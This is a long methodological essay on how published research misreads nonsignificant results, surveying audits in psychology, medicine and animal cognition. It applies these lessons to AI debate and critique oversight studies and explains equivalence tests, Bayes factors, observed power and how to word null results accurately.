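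The researchers acknowledge that five pairings support only a hypothesis, and that they cannot separate the critic's advantage from the models' general capability. In the abstract, however, they describe the condition as a check that "predicts when debate will help", although they identified it from these five pairings and did not test it on new ones. In 2026 papers, Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both repeat that debate helps "only when" the critic or debaters classify answers better than the judge, without mentioning that the finding rests on only five pairings.

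Although the five pairings produced thousands of verdicts, they provide only five observations for predicting what debate would do for a new pairing. The five lifts average 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the pairings were a random sample of possible pairings, the interval for the average lift would run from about −1 to +19. Even that interval may be too optimistic, because the pairings are not a random sample. Both logic pairings are in the successful group, and both unsuccessful pairings are on code.

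### A summary rewritten to sound stronger

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal presented the work on LessWrong in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. According to a note at the top, one of them wrote a new summary that "states our results more strongly" after feedback that the original "undersells the paper". A more cautious list of takeaways appears further down and may be the original summary.

| | New summary | Takeaways further down |
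|---|---|---|
| When debate helped | When the judge was "above a capabilities threshold" | On "three of five" pairings |
| The other two pairings | Judges "failed to improve" | "Basically null" |
| Rebuttals | They "do not help debate in our case" | Removing them left scores "essentially unchanged" where debate helped, with no claim about training |

The data give little support to the capabilities threshold, the main addition in the new summary. The researchers state in the paper that a judge's raw capability does not predict where debate helps. If the threshold is the share of problems a judge can solve by itself, it would have to fall between 59% and 65% on code but below 13% on the logic puzzles. If it is skill at judging solutions without help, the judges are in the wrong order. With the original prompt, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.79 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66, yet debate helped only the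 Qwen judge.

Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, also cut the lift from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The new summary lists judges that were "already as strong as the strong critic" among the failures. Those judges had too little to gain from the critic, which is a different problem from being below a threshold.

The takeaways are closer to the data, although "basically null" still gives no limit on the size of the effect. The list also reports the larger Qwen lift as 14 points and omits the lower estimate of 7.3. Elasky and colleagues mention the sensitivity to the prompt and the small number of pairings near the end of the post, under "Current concerns". The new summary leaves out both caveats and gives no intervals. Intervals would have made the positive results look strong without a significance threshold, since all three intervals in the main comparison start above 6 points.

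## How common these misreadings are in other sciences

Researchers in psychology, medicine and animal behaviour have counted how often published papers misread nonsignificant results. The share that treated "nonsignificant" as "no effect" ranges from under a quarter to more than four-fifths. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a mistake and which papers they included. Other researchers have found that the wording of a nonsignificant result often changes what readers believe.

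### "No effect" in psychology

Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, read the abstracts of all 412 empirical articles with human participants that three leading psychology journals published in 2015. They found 137 statements reporting a nonsignificant result or the absence of an effect. In 98 of these (72%), the authors inferred from a nonsignificant result that there was no effect.

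Only 32 of the 98 made a general claim, such as that an intervention has no effect. The other 66 described just the people in the study, as in "there was no difference between the groups". Aczel and colleagues count these as mistakes too, because the observed difference is almost never exactly zero and the point of a significance test is to learn about a wider population. They concede that the writers may not have meant such sentences literally and that expert readers may understand them correctly. If these 66 are not counted as mistakes, the rate is 23%.

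Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that mentioned a nonsignificant result in the discussion section. The articles came from ten journals and were published in 2009, 2015 or 2021. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 81% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect (95% interval 76% to 85%), and that 58% claim in general terms that there is no effect. About 5% explicitly discuss the possibility that a real effect went undetected. None of the 599 specified the smallest effect that would matter.

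The 81% is probably too high as an estimate of how often authors misread nonsignificant results. When an article discussed several such results, the researchers chose the statement that best revealed the authors' understanding, which was very often the mistaken one. The figure is therefore closer to the share of articles with at least one suspect sentence.

The coding was also unreliable. Two people independently chose and coded a statement from each of 60 articles, and they agreed on whether the article made the mistake only 70% of the time. Two coders who each independently picked 81% of the articles at random and labeled them as making the mistake would agree 69% of the time. The coders may have used the label less often at first, which would lower chance agreement, and the lead researchers later settled every disagreement under stricter rules. But the interval from 76% to 85% accounts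 only for the sampling of articles, not for uncertainty about the labels.

Murphy and colleagues had expected the mistake to become rarer. Their estimates for the three years are 82%, 85% and 78%, and the odds of the mistake in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28. They write that they did not find a change, possibly because of low power. This reading is right because the interval includes a halving of the odds.

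### One sentence, two verdicts

Audits differ in which wordings they count as mistakes. Murphy and colleagues accepted "We did not find an effect" in their psychology audit, but Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023) counted it as a mistake in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*. Murphy and colleagues counted "The groups were similar" as a mistake, while Farrar and colleagues gave it a separate category. Farrar and colleagues classed "no main effect" as ambiguous, and a reviewer of their paper objected that it means the same as "no effect". (Parrish and colleagues used those words for the central result of their two-turn debate study.) Round figures for science as a whole, such as the "about 50%" of papers and conference presentations in a 2026 University of Oxford announcement, don't show which wordings were counted as mistakes.

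Farrar and colleagues studied 283 articles, chosen because the title or abstract contained a claim based on a nonsignificant result. They found "no effect" wording in 41% of the statements in results sections, 63% of those in abstracts, and 84% of the titles that mentioned such a result (37 of 44).

Farrar and colleagues also compared how papers described the same result in the results section and the abstract. Of 119 results correctly described as nonsignificant in the results section, 67 (56%) were described as "no effect" in the abstract. Both descriptions were judged by the same rules, so the shift is harder to explain by a strict definition of misreading. They suggest that word limits and the rewards for bolder claims may be responsible.

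They also raise the best defence of the practice, which is that it is a convenient shorthand. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of significance testing, described "accepting" a hypothesis in those terms. If scientists read "there were no differences (p > 0.05)" as "there were no significant differences", the language is loose but misleads nobody. That is plausible in a results section, where the p-value is beside the claim, but a title gives readers no p-value to correct the claim with.

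### Unsupported claims and false ones

These audits count claims that the authors had not justified, many of which may still be true. How many are false depends on power. If a share r of the effects that researchers test are real and the power to detect them is P, then the share of nonsignificant results with a real effect behind them is

r(1 − P) / [ r(1 − P) + 0.95(1 − r) ]

When half of the tested effects are real, 17% of nonsignificant results come from tests of real effects if power is 80%. The share rises to 39% if power is 38%, as in the invented study with 100 judgments per arm. If two fields with these levels of power both described their nonsignificant results as showing no effect, the field with smaller studies would be wrong more than twice as often.

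To measure how well the psychology data supported "no effect", Aczel and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for 63 of the tests. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are under a specified alternative. In 45 cases, the data were between 3 and 10 times as probable if there was no effect. Only two Bayes factors exceeded 10, both from studies with more than 300 participants. Most of the claims therefore had some support, but few had strong support. With another reasonable choice of alternative, only 16 of the 63 Bayes factors exceeded 3.

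Null results from large medical trials can be strong evidence that an effect is absent. In *The New England Journal of Medicine*, 45 of the 207 original articles published in 2015 reported a null result for a main outcome. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (2018) describes the evidence for no effect in these articles as strong but variable.

### Intervals that authors print and then ignore

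Medical journals have long required confidence intervals, so their papers can show whether printing an interval is enough to prevent misreading. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined 50 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes from four leading journals. All dated from 2017 to 2019, after the American Statistical Association had published a widely cited warning about p-values.

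Of 50 trial abstracts, 48 gave a confidence interval. Yet 28 (56%) concluded that the treatments did not differ, and another 19 (38%) said little more than that the difference was not significant. One acknowledged uncertainty, and two favored one of the treatments. Only one used the values inside the interval to justify its conclusion.

Hemming and colleagues give the example of a trial that compared a procedure for opening narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients. The procedure increased exercise time by 16.6 seconds more than the placebo, with an interval from −8.9 to +42.0. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside that interval. They nevertheless concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than the placebo.

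### "A strong trend" and other favourable wording

The opposite mistake, reading a nonsignificant difference as support for an effect, is harder to count because authors can make it in many ways. *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends* (Otte, Vinkers and colleagues, 2022) searched the full text of trial reports for 505 phrases such as "marginally significant" and "a strong trend". At least one appeared in 8.65% of the reports, and that share stayed stable from 1990 to 2020.

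That figure is a share of all trials, including the many with clearly significant results, so the rate among trials that narrowly missed significance must be higher. But the list also includes phrases that can be accurate. "Failed to reach statistical significance", which appeared in 2,578 trials, is accurate, and "a significant trend" may refer to a test for trend that was significant.

Otte and colleagues extracted nearly 12,000 p-values that directly followed one of the phrases. The median was 0.06, and only about one in twenty was above 0.15, so medical authors seem to use such language mostly for results that nearly reached the threshold. The trend that Michael and colleagues described in their 2023 debate study is unusual by that standard, because the two changes behind it had p-values of about 0.24 and 0.32.

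Such results are also scarce among claims of no effect. In the animal studies, only 5.6% of the p-values behind negative claims were between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 8% to 20% in simulated research with 10% to 80% power. Farrar and colleagues think researchers present the missing results as trends. If so, the same literature can contain both mistakes, and which one a researcher makes depends partly on the size of the p-value.

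Medical researchers use a broader term, "spin", for reporting that stresses a treatment's benefits despite a nonsignificant primary result, or that distracts readers from that result, whatever the motive. Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined the 72 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome among 616 trial reports published in December 2006. They found spin in 13 titles (18%, interval 10% to 29%) and 42 abstract conclusions (58%, interval 46% to 70%). *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* similarly found spin anywhere in the abstract in 57% of 93 cardiovascular trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes.

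Hemming and colleagues found that only two of 50 abstracts presented one treatment as better. Authors in the most selective journals may make the opposite mistake from authors elsewhere, or habits may have changed in the decade between the two audits. The definitions also differ, since spin includes subtler tactics than calling one treatment better. The two audits don't provide enough information to tell these explanations apart.

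### Comparisons that nobody tested

The usual reference for the "it works here but not there" error is an audit by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, who reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals (Leiden Psychology Blog, *Statistical errors in neuroscience*). About half of the papers that needed to compare two effects did so incorrectly, without testing the interaction (Scientifically Sound, *Confused interactions*, 2019).

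A related mistake is common in trials of tinnitus treatments. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found that 40 of 87 trial reports (46%) focused on changes within each group instead of the difference between the groups. Reporting only that the treated patients improved leaves out the comparison that randomisation makes possible.

The shares in these audits have very different denominators:

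| Audit | What the share is a share of | What counts as a mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | 137 negative statements in psychology abstracts | Any claim of no effect | 72% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant result (599 sampled) | Any claim of no effect, or of similarity | 81% |
| Farrar and colleagues | 278 negative statements in animal-research abstracts | Any claim of no effect, including "did not find" | 63% |
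| Hemming and colleagues | 50 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Abstract concludes that there is no difference | 56% |
| Boutron and colleagues, 2010 | 72 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | Spin in the abstract's conclusion | 58% |
| Otte and colleagues | All 567,758 trial reports | Any of 505 phrases | 8.65% |
| Nieuwenhuis and colleagues | Neuroscience papers that compare two effects | No test of the difference | About half |

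"No effect" wording appears in 13% of all 283 animal-research titles, which is lower than the 18% of medical titles that contain spin. The animal-research figure rises to 84% among titles that mention a nonsignificant result, but that figure isn't comparable with the 18%, which covers every medical title in the sample.

### What the wording does to readers

Misleading wording, or spin, matters less if readers recognize it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review of 35 reports, found only two that had examined how spin affects readers. Several experiments have appeared since.

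One of the two was a trial by Boutron and colleagues (2014), *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, in which 300 clinicians each read an abstract from a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Half read the original, which contained spin, and half read a version with the spin removed. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval 0.07 to 1.35, p = 0.030), even though they thought the trial was less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full article.

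In a similar 2017 experiment with 622 Japanese primary care physicians, ratings of benefit were 0.07 points higher for the overstated abstracts, with an interval from −0.28 to +0.42 (p = 0.69). That interval excludes an effect as large as the earlier estimate. In the Japanese experiment, both versions of each abstract stated the numerical result for the primary outcome, which the researchers added where the original had omitted it. Seeing the numbers may have protected readers from the spin, but the difference between the two experiments doesn't establish that.

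The two trials do not establish this. Their estimates differ by 0.64 points, with a rough interval from −0.1 to +1.4 and a p-value of about 0.09. Only one trial's result is significant, but the evidence that the two results differ is weak. Even a clear difference might have come from the choice of abstracts or physicians.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction as the cancer trial. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) describes a moderate rise in physiotherapists' confidence in a treatment. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, patients and caregivers who read news stories about drug studies rated the drugs 1.7 to 2.3 points more beneficial when the stories contained spin. These effects may be larger because the readers lacked training or because a news story has more room for spin than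 an abstract.

*Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) reports an experiment on how crossing the significance threshold affects readers' judgments. Participants read about an invented trial in which one back-pain drug beat another by 1.31 points on a disability scale. Some saw this result with p = 0.04 and a confidence interval from 0.08 to 2.54, and others saw it with p = 0.06 and an interval from −0.08 to 2.70. The evidence is almost the same in both versions. The 297 people who finished the study rated their agreement that the first drug was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

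| Version of the abstract | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| p = 0.04, no spin | 7 |
| p = 0.04, with spin | 7 |
| p = 0.06, with spin | 6 |
| p = 0.06, no spin | 1 |

The p-value alone does not explain the gap between 7 and 1. The p = 0.04 version without spin concluded that the drug "was significantly better", while its counterpart reported no statistically significant difference, so readers may have responded more to the stated conclusion than to the p-value. The study also used only one invented abstract, and 81% of the readers were students.

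The score of 1 is still striking because that version of the abstract contained no false statement and used the phrasing that most of the audits accept as correct. A reader who understood it as inconclusive might have answered 4, the neutral option. At least three-quarters of the group chose 1, the strongest disagreement, even though the estimate and nearly all of the interval favoured the drug. Some may have meant only that the trial had not proved the drug better. But if many took "no significant difference" to mean "not better", readers can conclude that a drug has no effect even when an author avoids those words.

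### Which figures carry over to oversight research

These percentages can't be used to estimate how common the misreadings are in papers on debate, critique or other AI help. The audits cover other fields with different conventions, and their rates depend heavily on definitions chosen to suit those fields. The best-known oversight studies can't provide a rate either, because they aren't a random sample and some are well known partly for their titles. A proper estimate would need a fixed definition and a random sample of papers. With 50 papers and a true rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 46% to 74%.

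The medical figures for spin apply least well to AI oversight research. The definition of spin requires a clearly identified primary outcome, and a paper that reports a dozen comparisons of protocols, judges and datasets without ranking them has none. Spin is also by definition favourable to the treatment, but oversight researchers have sometimes overstated unfavourable results, as in the title of the two-turn debate study.

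The shift in wording between the body of a paper and its abstract is more likely to occur across fields, because abstracts in every field are short and written to attract readers. The abstract and appendix by Elasky and colleagues differ in the same way. The 56% rate from animal research still shouldn't be applied to other fields, because Farrar and colleagues selected papers that had a negative claim in the title or abstract.

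Even leading medical journals have published papers that report an interval and ignore it in the next sentence. Oversight researchers can make the same mistake, as Carro and colleagues did with their transfer results.

Anyone can calculate an oversight study's power from its sample size, so there is no need to borrow evidence from other fields. Power varies so much between studies that similar wording can rest on very different evidence. The minimum detectable effect was about 18 points in the 2023 comparison with GPT-4 that the paper summed up as "no difference", but only 3 to 5 points in the two code comparisons that Elasky and colleagues called null.

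## How to report a null result in an oversight study

Suppose two teams test whether written critiques from an AI model help judges. In both studies, judges are right 70% of the time without critiques and 71% with them. One team collects 200 independent judgments per arm and the other collects 2,000. Neither difference is significant, but only the team with 2,000 judgments per arm can fairly report that critiques didn't help enough to matter.

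### The smallest gain that would matter

Before collecting data, each team should name the smallest gain that would matter to it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical reform, gives the example of a school district that decides in advance how much a reading app must raise scores to justify the licences and the teachers' time. Oversight researchers can start from the money and time the help takes, or from the gap they want it to close. If experts score 90% on these questions, the teams might require critiques to close a quarter of the 20-point gap, or 5 points.

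The reason for choosing a margin matters as much as its size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare eight top-scoring models, because that is far below the gap of 30 to 48 points between them and the next group. But a difference between the top models could be much smaller than that gap and still matter. The paper also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which is good practice.

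Researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin can follow *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and use the smallest effect their sample gives them adequate power to examine. For the team with 200 judgments per arm, that is about 13 points. That margin is wide, but it at least makes clear how little the study can rule out.

Lakens also describes a rule for replications that sets the margin at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For the 2023 comparison of human debate with consultancy, that is about 8 points. A replication that excluded gains of 8 points or more would cast doubt on the original result, though a smaller benefit could still exist.

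### The estimate and its interval

The main result needs an estimate, an interval, and the numbers of judgments, judges and questions. The sample output of *evalci* shows most of this on one line, giving the difference, its 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items. The smaller team would write that accuracy was 1 point higher with critiques (95% interval −8 to +10). The larger team's interval is −2 to +4.

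The p-values are 0.83 for the smaller study and 0.49 for the larger one, so anyone who took a high p-value as support for "no effect" would wrongly trust the smaller study more.

### An equivalence test with one pass and one failure

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis of no effect. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researchers have to reject that. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST. With a margin of m points, the hypotheses to reject are

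true gain ≤ −m  and  true gain ≥ +m

and the test statistics are

z₁ = (d + m) / SE  and  z₂ = (d − m) / SE

where d is the observed gain and SE its standard error. The team can claim equivalence only if z₁ is at least 1.645 and z₂ is at most −1.645, which are the one-sided 5% limits. Here m is 5.

| | 200 judgments per arm | 2,000 judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gain | +1.0 point | +1.0 point |
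| Standard error | 4.56 points | 1.44 points |
| Test against a loss of 5 points or more | z₁ = 1.32, p = 0.09 | z₁ = 4.16, p < 0.001 |
| Test against a gain of 5 points or more | z₂ = −0.88, p = 0.19 | z₂ = −2.77, p = 0.003 |
| 90% interval | −6.5 to +8.5 | −1.4 to +3.4 |
| Equivalent within 5 points? | Not shown | Yes |

Both tests have to succeed, so Lakens reports only the larger p-value, here 0.19 and 0.003. One can also check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error. Requiring a 95% interval to lie inside the margin is slightly stricter.

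The smaller team has not shown that critiques help. Its result is undetermined, neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it. The team's study was too small to pass the equivalence test, whatever its result. At about 70% accuracy, a study with fewer than roughly 450 judgments per arm has a 90% interval too wide to fit inside the equivalence margin, even if the two scores are identical. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero requires about 1,440 judgments per arm. Detecting a true 5-point gain with an ordinary significance test requires about 1,250.

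A result can also be both significant and equivalent. With 20,000 judgments per arm, the same 1-point gain would have p = 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Critiques would help, but by too little to matter to this team.

If nobody set a margin beforehand, researchers can still report the smallest margin the data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. For the two invented studies, these margins would be 8.5 and 3.4 points, the ends of their 90% intervals farther from zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" and rightly does not treat them as declarations of equivalence, since any study passes a test whose margin comes from its own data. It classes one result with a bound of 0.427 standard deviations as inconclusive rather than null.

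A study can pass the test even if the team ran the experiment badly. Lakens points out that incompetence can more easily produce a null result than a positive one. For example, a team that prompts its critic badly may get a precise estimate of only the value of bad critiques.

### Bayes factors and their alternatives

Written in favour of no effect, a Bayes factor is

BF = probability of the data if the gain is zero / probability of the data under the alternative

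A value of 5 means the data were five times as probable with no effect. An ordinary p-value can't express support for the null in this way, but a Bayes factor requires the researchers to say what the alternative is. If the alternative is a gain of exactly g points, then, with normally distributed error,

BF = exp{ [(d − g)² − d²] / (2 × SE²) }

More often, researchers spread the alternative over many effects, for instance with a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Then

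BF = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp{ −d²τ² / [2 × SE² × (τ² + SE²)] }

| Alternative to "no effect" | BF for no effect, 200 per arm | BF for no effect, 2,000 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of exactly 2 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A gain of exactly 5 points | 1.4 | 37 |
| Effects spread around zero, τ = 5 points | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Effects spread around zero, τ = 20 points | 4.4 | 11 |

The larger study strongly favors no effect over a 5-point gain, but it doesn't favor no effect over a 2-point gain, because the observed gain of 1 point is midway between zero and 2. With the widest alternative, even the smaller study seems to support the null, with a Bayes factor of 4.4. This is mainly because that alternative predicts the data poorly. It gives a 7% chance to gains above 30 points, which are impossible when judges start at 70%.

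Patra and Jha show the same dependence in a significant result. Their reading-app trial has p = 0.034, and its Bayes factor for an effect falls from 2.6 to 2.2 to 1.3 as the alternative widens. They also warn that evidence for an effect of exactly zero differs from evidence that an effect is too small to matter. A team that reports a Bayes factor should choose the alternative before seeing the data, state it, and show the result for at least one other reasonable alternative.

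### Why observed power adds nothing

Reviewers sometimes ask the authors of a nonsignificant result to calculate its power, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. For an ordinary two-sided test,

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors, ignoring its sign. The p-value depends on z alone, and so does observed power. A result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%. Scores of 70 and 77 out of 100 give p = 0.26 and an observed power of about 20%, and so would any other study with p = 0.26, however large.

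Among nonsignificant results, higher observed power means a smaller p-value, which is more evidence against the null. People who use observed power usually argue the opposite, that a nonsignificant result with high power supports the null. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the "power approach paradox".

They object on similar grounds to using minimum detectable effects to interpret finished studies. In their example, the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, yet the data do not exclude 4. This happened in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where one endpoint has a minimum detectable effect of 0.144 standard deviations but a 95% interval that reaches −0.190. The 2026 debate appendix that states its nulls as minimum detectable effects has the same problem.

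A power calculation done after a study can still describe how sensitive the design was if it uses an effect size chosen independently of the results, such as the 5-point margin. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that criticisms of observed power do not apply to every analysis done after data collection.

### Judges, questions and interactions

Real judgments share judges and questions, so the standard error in all these calculations has to allow for both. One way is a mixed regression model with terms for both:

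log-odds of a right answer = a + b·H + (u + v·H) + (w + x·H)

H is 1 with critiques and 0 without, and b is the average effect of critiques. Each judge has a general skill level, u, and an extra benefit from critiques, v. Each question has its own ease, w, and its own extra benefit from critiques, x. Leaving out v can make the estimate of b look too precise, as in a secondary analysis of the preregistered study of research guidance.

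With few judges, the model can't estimate reliably how much they vary, so a simpler analysis is often safer. If every judge works in both conditions, the team can calculate one average gain per judge and analyse those gains. Suppose ten judges have gains with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 90% interval then extends 7 points on either side of the average, so the study cannot pass a 5-point equivalence test. It would need about 50 judges for an 80% chance of passing if the true average gain were zero. This analysis accounts for uncertainty from the choice of judges but not from the choice of questions.

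Pairing helps equivalence tests just as it helps ordinary tests. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares each text segment's scores under the two conditions, then repeats the test without pairing as a check.

A claim that critiques help weak judges but not strong ones needs an estimate and interval for the difference between the two gains. In the regression, this difference is the coefficient on the product of H and an indicator for the type of judge. A claim that critiques help both groups equally needs an equivalence test on the same difference. With independent judgments and a 5-point margin, that test takes about 2,900 judgments in each of four arms.

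The team should also state the scale on which it tested for an interaction. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% are about equal in log-odds, but the first is 10 percentage points and the second is 3, so an interaction can exist on one scale and not on the other.

### What to write down in advance

A preregistration for an oversight study should name the primary comparison, the margin, the statistical model, and the rules for excluding judges and for stopping. It can also commit the researchers to an interpretation of a null result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, quotes such a commitment from its registration: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

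The stopping rule matters because oversight data often arrive in batches. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking an ordinary p-value 100 times and stopping at the first one below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies with no true effect. One planned check halfway through does not raise the false positive rate if the thresholds are stricter, about 0.005 at the midpoint and 0.048 at the end.

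Journals can go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology that found a positive result for the first hypothesis in 44% of these Registered Reports and 96% of standard articles. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from unpublished null results and how much from flexible analysis, but either would distort a literature as small as the one on debate.

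### How evalstats words its own null results

Much of the standard advice on intervals assumes large samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which many AI researchers use by default, were usually too narrow at this size. When answers to the same questions were marked right or wrong under two conditions, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions. Arawjo recommends an adjusted formula (Bonett–Price) instead. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, implements the paper's recommendations and gives no statistics below 15 items.

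In this paper, a "judge" is an AI model that scores outputs in place of human raters, so it is part of the measurement. The package corrects the judge's scores using a random sample of human ratings. Most oversight experiments have an answer key and don't need this correction, but a team that uses a model to label debate transcripts does.

One of several null results in Arawjo's demonstrations comes from a student who compares eight prompts on 20 items and finds almost nothing significant. Arawjo rightly says to expect this from 20 items spread over 28 comparisons, and suggests using about 80 items. In repeated draws from the data, the package ruled out the worst prompt 3% of the time with 20 items and 97% of the time with 80.

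Another demonstration, on synthetic data, is less careful. An AI judge scores feedback written in two styles, and the difference is −0.08 points out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to +0.98. Arawjo writes that the judge "sees no real difference", and evalstats reports a tie. The true gain was 1.5 points. It fell outside the interval because the AI judge favoured longer text, and even a narrow interval does not protect against such bias. After correction with 15 human-rated items per style, the estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

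The sample write-up for a third demonstration compares essay quality across four topics. It reports "no significant difference" (p = 0.31), then says follow-up tests "likewise found no difference", dropping the word "significant". It gives no interval, partly because evalstats has no validated intervals for comparing separate groups. The conclusion is nearly right, because human ratings of all the essays average between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale, but a reader could not have known that from p = 0.31.

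The package's label "tie" is also a problem because it applies to any pair the test cannot separate. Two prompts with very different true accuracies can "tie" on 20 items, so "not distinguished" would be more accurate.

### Whether to keep a significance threshold

Statisticians who agree on all this still disagree about whether to call results significant or nonsignificant at all. In 2019 Amrhein, Greenland and McShane proposed retiring the practice, and more than 800 people signed in support. Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, objected that science needs a filter, even if p < 0.05 is a weak one. A researcher with p = 0.09 who wants to claim an effect must now either manipulate the analysis to get below 0.05 or spin the result as a "trend". Without a threshold, he argued, researchers could claim any result as a signal and could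 always deny that a later study had refuted it. He also thought the proposal one-sided because it addressed unjustified claims of no difference but not unjustified claims of a difference.

Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) replied in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* that filtering results by statistical significance makes the noise worse. P-values vary a great deal from one study to the next, so selecting on them favours overestimates, and researchers then treat the nonsignificant results as zero. They recommended that researchers report estimates and uncertainty for all results, and base decisions on costs, benefits and likelihoods. They answered the warning of "statistical anarchy" by saying that the journal *Epidemiology* had banned statistical significance in 1990 and become a leader in its field.

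Lakens defends thresholds, but not 0.05 for every purpose. According to Patra and Jha's summary, Lakens and co-authors would choose the threshold case by case, based on the costs of errors, prior plausibility and sample size. Mayo (2019) also wants researchers to balance error rates according to context and still report the exact p-value. These defenders worry about flexibility after the results are in, so they need a threshold that is fixed beforehand, whatever its value. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, adds that some proposed replacements still use a threshold. For example, accepting a treatment when its interval lies above the smallest meaningful effect is still a test with a yes-or-no answer.

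The same is true of the equivalence test, so a strict opponent of thresholds would drop the verdict "passes" and discuss the interval of −1.4 to +3.4 directly. The two camps disagree mainly about what researchers would do with that freedom, and the oversight cases partly support both sides. In the 2023 debate study, the researchers used a threshold but still treated one nonsignificant difference as no difference and two others as a trend, so a threshold alone did not prevent flexible interpretation. But a rule fixed in advance for interpreting nonsignificant results would have excluded at least one of those readings.

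A team reporting a null result can largely satisfy both demands by publishing the full interval and judging it against a margin set beforehand. *The New England Journal of Medicine* adopted a related compromise in 2019, quoted in *(Excerpts from) ‘P-Value Thresholds’* (2019), which limits thresholds for claiming an effect to analyses whose plan controls false positives.

### Rewriting the sentences

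These invented sentences describe the two critique studies, the assistant that raised scores from 70 to 77, and its comparison with a stronger assistant.

| Where | Flawed | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Title, inconclusive result | AI Critiques Do Not Help Human Judges | Do AI Critiques Help Human Judges? An Inconclusive Test |
| Title, informative null | AI Critiques Have No Effect on Judges | AI Critiques Bring Judges No Gain of 5 Points or More on Logic Puzzles |
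| Abstract, inconclusive result | Critiques had no effect on judges' accuracy (p = 0.83). | Accuracy was 71% with critiques and 70% without. The 95% interval for the difference, −8 to +10 points, includes gains and losses large enough to matter. |
| Abstract, hoped-for trend | Accuracy trended upward with the assistant. | Accuracy was 7 points higher with the assistant, but the interval (−5 to +19) includes a loss. |
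| Abstract, two assistants | The strong assistant helped, but the weak one did not. | The gain was 14 points with the strong assistant and 7 with the weak one. The difference between those gains is uncertain (−10 to +24). |
| Blog, inconclusive result | We tried critiques, and they don't work. | We tried critiques on a small set of puzzles. They could have helped by 10 points or hurt by 8, so we still don't know. |
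| Blog, informative null | New study proves AI critiques are useless. | On logic puzzles, critiques from one model gave judges less than the 5-point gain the researchers were looking for. |

The accurate versions take about two and a half times as many words. In titles, that means only two extra words for the inconclusive result and seven for the informative null, though "inconclusive" will probably attract fewer readers. But in an abstract, four comparisons written this way could add 60 words or more, about a quarter of a 250-word limit, so most authors will have room for an interval only on the primary comparison. They can report the other comparisons in the results section and keep any conclusion that depends on them out of the abstract.
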